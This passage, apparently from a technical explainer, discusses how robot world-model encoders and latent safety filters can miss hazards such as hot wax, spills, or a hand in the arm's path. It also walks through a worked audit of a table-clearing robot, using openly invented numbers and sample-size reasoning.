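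In the test of the estimation gap, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. With both an ordinary camera and a thermal camera, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials.

To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera showed spilled rice clearly but not what was inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

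Kim and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about safety each sensor removes:

share removed = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y).

Here Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing the observation X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left afterwards. The estimate of H(Y | X) comes from a linear probe, so a better probe might find more information than these figures show.

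| Is the scene unsafe now? | Camera | Other sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax too hot | 0.22 | 0.80 (thermal) | 0.85 |
| Rice spilled | 0.96 | 0.22 (touch) | 0.97 |

The camera-only probe for the wax was right 87% of the time, which sounds better than 0.22, but its accuracy was only 63% when calculated separately for the safe and unsafe cases and then averaged. For the rice, a score of 0.96 would pass almost any probe test, yet the same camera gives little warning of a spill. A tester should therefore also train a probe to predict what happens a second or two later.

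The researchers partly closed the first gap, without adding a thermal camera to the finished robot, by training the world model to reconstruct thermal images from ordinary ones. The robot then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but usually earlier than necessary, at an average thermal brightness of 0.52 when the limit was 0.75. With a real thermal camera, it waited until 0.70. The ordinary image still removed only 0.15 of the uncertainty. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but not how to tell how hot it was.

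The same applies to any goal distance computed from ordinary photographs. If the picture doesn't show whether the coffee is scalding, the distance can't depend on that, even if the encoder is retrained.

### Dangers that the encoder discards

An encoder's embedding can also omit a danger that is plainly visible in the scene. The encoder compresses each scene, so it gives some different scenes the same embedding. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, October 2026) analyses when this makes a danger undetectable.

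Their main illustration is a cart that balances a pole while rolling along a track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and speed of rotation but discards the cart's position, although the cart has to stay within 2 metres of the centre. They started two runs with the pole in the same state but the carts in different places and moving at different speeds. The embeddings and control forces were identical throughout, but one cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds and the other off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. A predictor could forecast these embeddings without error, so a low forecast error would not reveal that the cart's position is missing.

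They also construct a system and prove that no monitor of its embeddings and actions can detect the danger. The missing quantity never affects later embeddings, it grows without any input from the controller, and safety keeps falling as it grows. If the missing quantity settles instead, a filter can remain safe by keeping a margin large enough to cover the model's error and the largest difference in safety between scenes that share an embedding. For the table-clearing robot, an embedding that didn't record the hand's position would need a margin for every place the hand might be, so the arm could never move over the table.

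Mootz and colleagues then trained 60 small encoders for the cart, half of them with an extra training term that made the cart's position readable. They estimated how much safety differed between states with nearly the same embedding, on a scale from 0 at the edge of the track to 1 at its centre. The median estimate was 0.80 for the ordinary encoders and 0.03 for the others. The model error did not show which group was better. The encoders received the physical state rather than images, and the researchers say their estimates can diagnose a problem but can't certify that an encoder is safe.

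Two of the same researchers ran the image experiment that comes closest to the missing test on people. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used a simulated maze in which a goal-image planner pushes a ball past a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes. Within each pair, the ball, goal and proposed action were the same, and only the block's position differed, making the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other.

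The camera image showed the block, but the block had almost no effect on the planner's embedding. The median displacement within a pair was about 0.001% of the median distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs. No formula that uses only this embedding, including the distance to the goal, could respond usefully to the block. A separate encoder, trained on the same images to predict which actions are hazardous, had a relative displacement of 88%.

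Unlike a person, the block never moves during an episode, so the encoder might treat a hand differently. The experiment also covers only one world model in one maze, but it shows how completely a planner's encoder can leave out a visible object that determines whether an action is safe.

### What a separate safety check costs

A goal distance doesn't have to represent danger if a separate component can reject dangerous plans. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters for the maze, each of which brakes the ball when the filter classifies an action as hazardous. They calibrated all three to let through about 2% of hazardous actions.

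| Source of the filter's information | Scene pairs told apart | Block hazards let through | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's embedding | 0% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| A planner embedding also trained on safety labels | 10% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 86% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

Without any filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The separate encoder cut these collision rates to 6% and 1% without reducing the number of goals reached. For these runs it used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions in the offline test. Adding safety labels to the planner's own training hardly helped.

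The third column matters for people because a robot's filter could meet an overall limit and still miss most of the situations that endanger a hand. The filter on the planner's embedding met its 2% limit over all hazards but missed 15% of those caused by the block, because it could detect the more common hazard of hitting a wall. Testers therefore need to count each kind of danger separately.

How much a safety filter restricts a robot also depends on what the robot can sense. Kim and colleagues calibrated their rice-pouring filters to let through about 12% of spills. Both the camera-only robot and the one with touch then spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch went ahead in 30 of 50 trials. The camera-only robot went ahead in 9, because it could limit spills only by refusing most pours.

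Another approach gives the robot a second picture, of something that must not happen. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the filter compares the current embedding with that of a constraint image, such as a photograph of objects in a forbidden part of the table, and intervenes before the two embeddings become too similar.

A constraint image works like a goal image, except that the system tries to stay away from it, so it has the same weaknesses. In a simulated driving task, Agrawal and colleagues first compared the world model's embeddings without adjusting them. The safety filter's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 75.5%, and it kept the car safe from 209 of 250 safe starting points. They then trained a small network on known car positions to adjust the embeddings before comparing them. Accuracy rose to 94.2%, and the car stayed safe from 231 starting points.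 On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, similarity between unadjusted DINOv2 embeddings was also a poor guide to safety. The method assumes that the constraint images are similar to those in the world model's training data.

The owner could photograph a hand under the gripper as a constraint image, but would have to audit it the same way as the goal image. A dimmer lamp, a different sleeve or any other nuisance change could stop the filter from intervening if it makes the current view look less like the constraint image.

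### A worked audit of the table-clearing robot

The numbers in this audit are invented. The owner collects 300 independent scenes with different mugs, tablecloths, people and arm positions. In each scene, the owner puts the camera on a tripod and photographs the table once as a baseline, then once for each of six changes. The arm stays switched off, and the volunteers who play a fallen person lie on a mat.

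The goal photograph shows the empty table in bright light. The yardstick, the median distance between unrelated scenes, is 20 units, and the noise floor is 1% of that. For each scene, the owner sets three candidate plans. The direct plan takes the mug by the shortest route, the detour keeps the arm at least 30 cm from any hand, and the third stops the arm. The planner can score all three without moving the arm.

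The owner writes down the pass marks and the decisions before looking at any results. The planner has to be right in 285 of 300 scenes for everyday matters, and in all of them for danger to a person.

| Change | Median displacement | Pass mark | Result | Decision if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light dimmed | 12% | Same plan ranks first in 285 | 262, fail | Take a new goal photograph when the light changes, then retest |
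| Mug added | 15% | Removing it beats leaving it in 285 | 296, pass | Replace the encoder |
| Hand beside the path | 11% | Direct plan beats detour in 285 | 291, pass | Accept slower work or adjust the cost |
| Hand in the path | 11% | Detour beats direct plan in 300 | 37, fail | Keep people away until a separate check passes |
| Person sitting clear of the arm | 30% | Direct plan beats stopping in 285 | 300, pass | Take the goal photograph with someone seated |
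| Person fallen beside the table | 32% | Stopping beats every plan that moves the arm in 300 | 0, fail | Add a separate rule that stops the arm |

The planner prefers the direct plan in 291 scenes when the hand is beside the path and in 263 when the hand is in the path, where it should do the opposite. Its pass for the hand beside the path therefore means little. A test of displacement alone would have missed this, because the two hand positions have the same displacement from the baseline. It would have been reassuring about people, since the hand moves the embedding about as much as the dimmed light does, and a person moves it more than a mug does.

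A better encoder wouldn't make the robot stop for a fallen person. Suppose the embeddings of the sitting and fallen person are 26% of the yardstick apart, so the encoder clearly distinguishes the two poses. Stopping still never scores best, because the goal photograph shows a clear table and a stopped arm leaves the mug on it. The person adds about the same amount to every plan's distance to the goal. Only a different objective or a separate rule can make the robot stop.

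When the owner retakes the goal photograph under the dimmed light, the same plan ranks first in 293 scenes, so retaking the photograph becomes part of the routine. To protect people, the owner adds a second encoder, trained on labelled pictures to stop the arm if the planned movement would come within 30 cm of someone or if anyone is lying on the floor. Each test of this check uses 300 new scenes, because the owner has already used the first 300 to decide what to fix.

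The new tests include pairs of changes, since a system that handles each change alone can fail when two occur together. Testing every pair with 300 sets of volunteers would take too long, so the owner chooses pairs that are likely in this room or that involve a large displacement.

| Scene | Pass mark | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in the path, bright light | Stops in 300 | 300, pass | Allow work in bright light if the other tests pass |
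| Hand in the path, dimmed light | Stops in 300 | 288, fail | Block the robot from running in dim light |
| Hand in the path, holding the added mug | Stops in 300 | 300, pass | Treat a held mug like an empty hand |
| Person fallen, dimmed light | Stops in 300 | 300, pass | Keep the floor rule |
| Hand beside the path, bright light | Stops needlessly in at most 60 | 48, pass | Accept the lost time |

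The last row keeps the owner from approving a check that stops the arm whenever anyone is in view. The 12 misses under dimmed light lead to a restriction. The owner can retrain the check with dim pictures and lift the restriction, but only after testing the check on scenes not used in the retraining.

Hot and cold coffee in the same lidded cup look identical, so the owner doesn't need to photograph them to know that a camera test can't tell them apart. The owner can add a thermal sensor, as Kim and colleagues did, or tell the robot to treat every lidded cup near a person as hot and accept that it will leave some cold cups on the table.

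### How many scenes are enough

The pass mark of 300 out of 300 does not show that the check never misses. If the true miss rate is p and the scenes are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest miss rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n.

| Independent scenes without a miss | Miss rate still plausible |
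|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% miss rate may be acceptable for a soft, slow arm but not for a heavy one. If a hand enters the arm's path ten times a day, that rate means about one miss every ten days. The owner has to decide beforehand what miss rate to tolerate and choose the number of scenes accordingly, or limit the arm's speed and force so that a miss does little harm.

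Independent results are hard to get with people. Suppose the 300 photographs show 20 volunteers 15 times each, and the check fails for certain skin tones or long sleeves. Photographs of the same volunteer will then tend to succeed or fail together. If they always do, the owner has only 20 independent results, and a miss rate of 14% is still plausible. Adding volunteers helps more than taking extra photographs of the same ones.

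Calibrating a filter takes fewer examples than this but gives a weaker assurance. The method that Mootz and colleagues use needs at least 1/δ − 1 hazardous examples to limit the miss rate to δ, or 49 examples for a limit of 2%. That limit holds on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can produce a filter that misses more. To show with 95% confidence that one finished filter misses no more than 2%, the owner needs to test it on 149 new hazardous scenes without a miss. Both figures apply only to hazards like those in the sample, so a filter calibrated on adults' hands may miss more often when a child reaches across the table.
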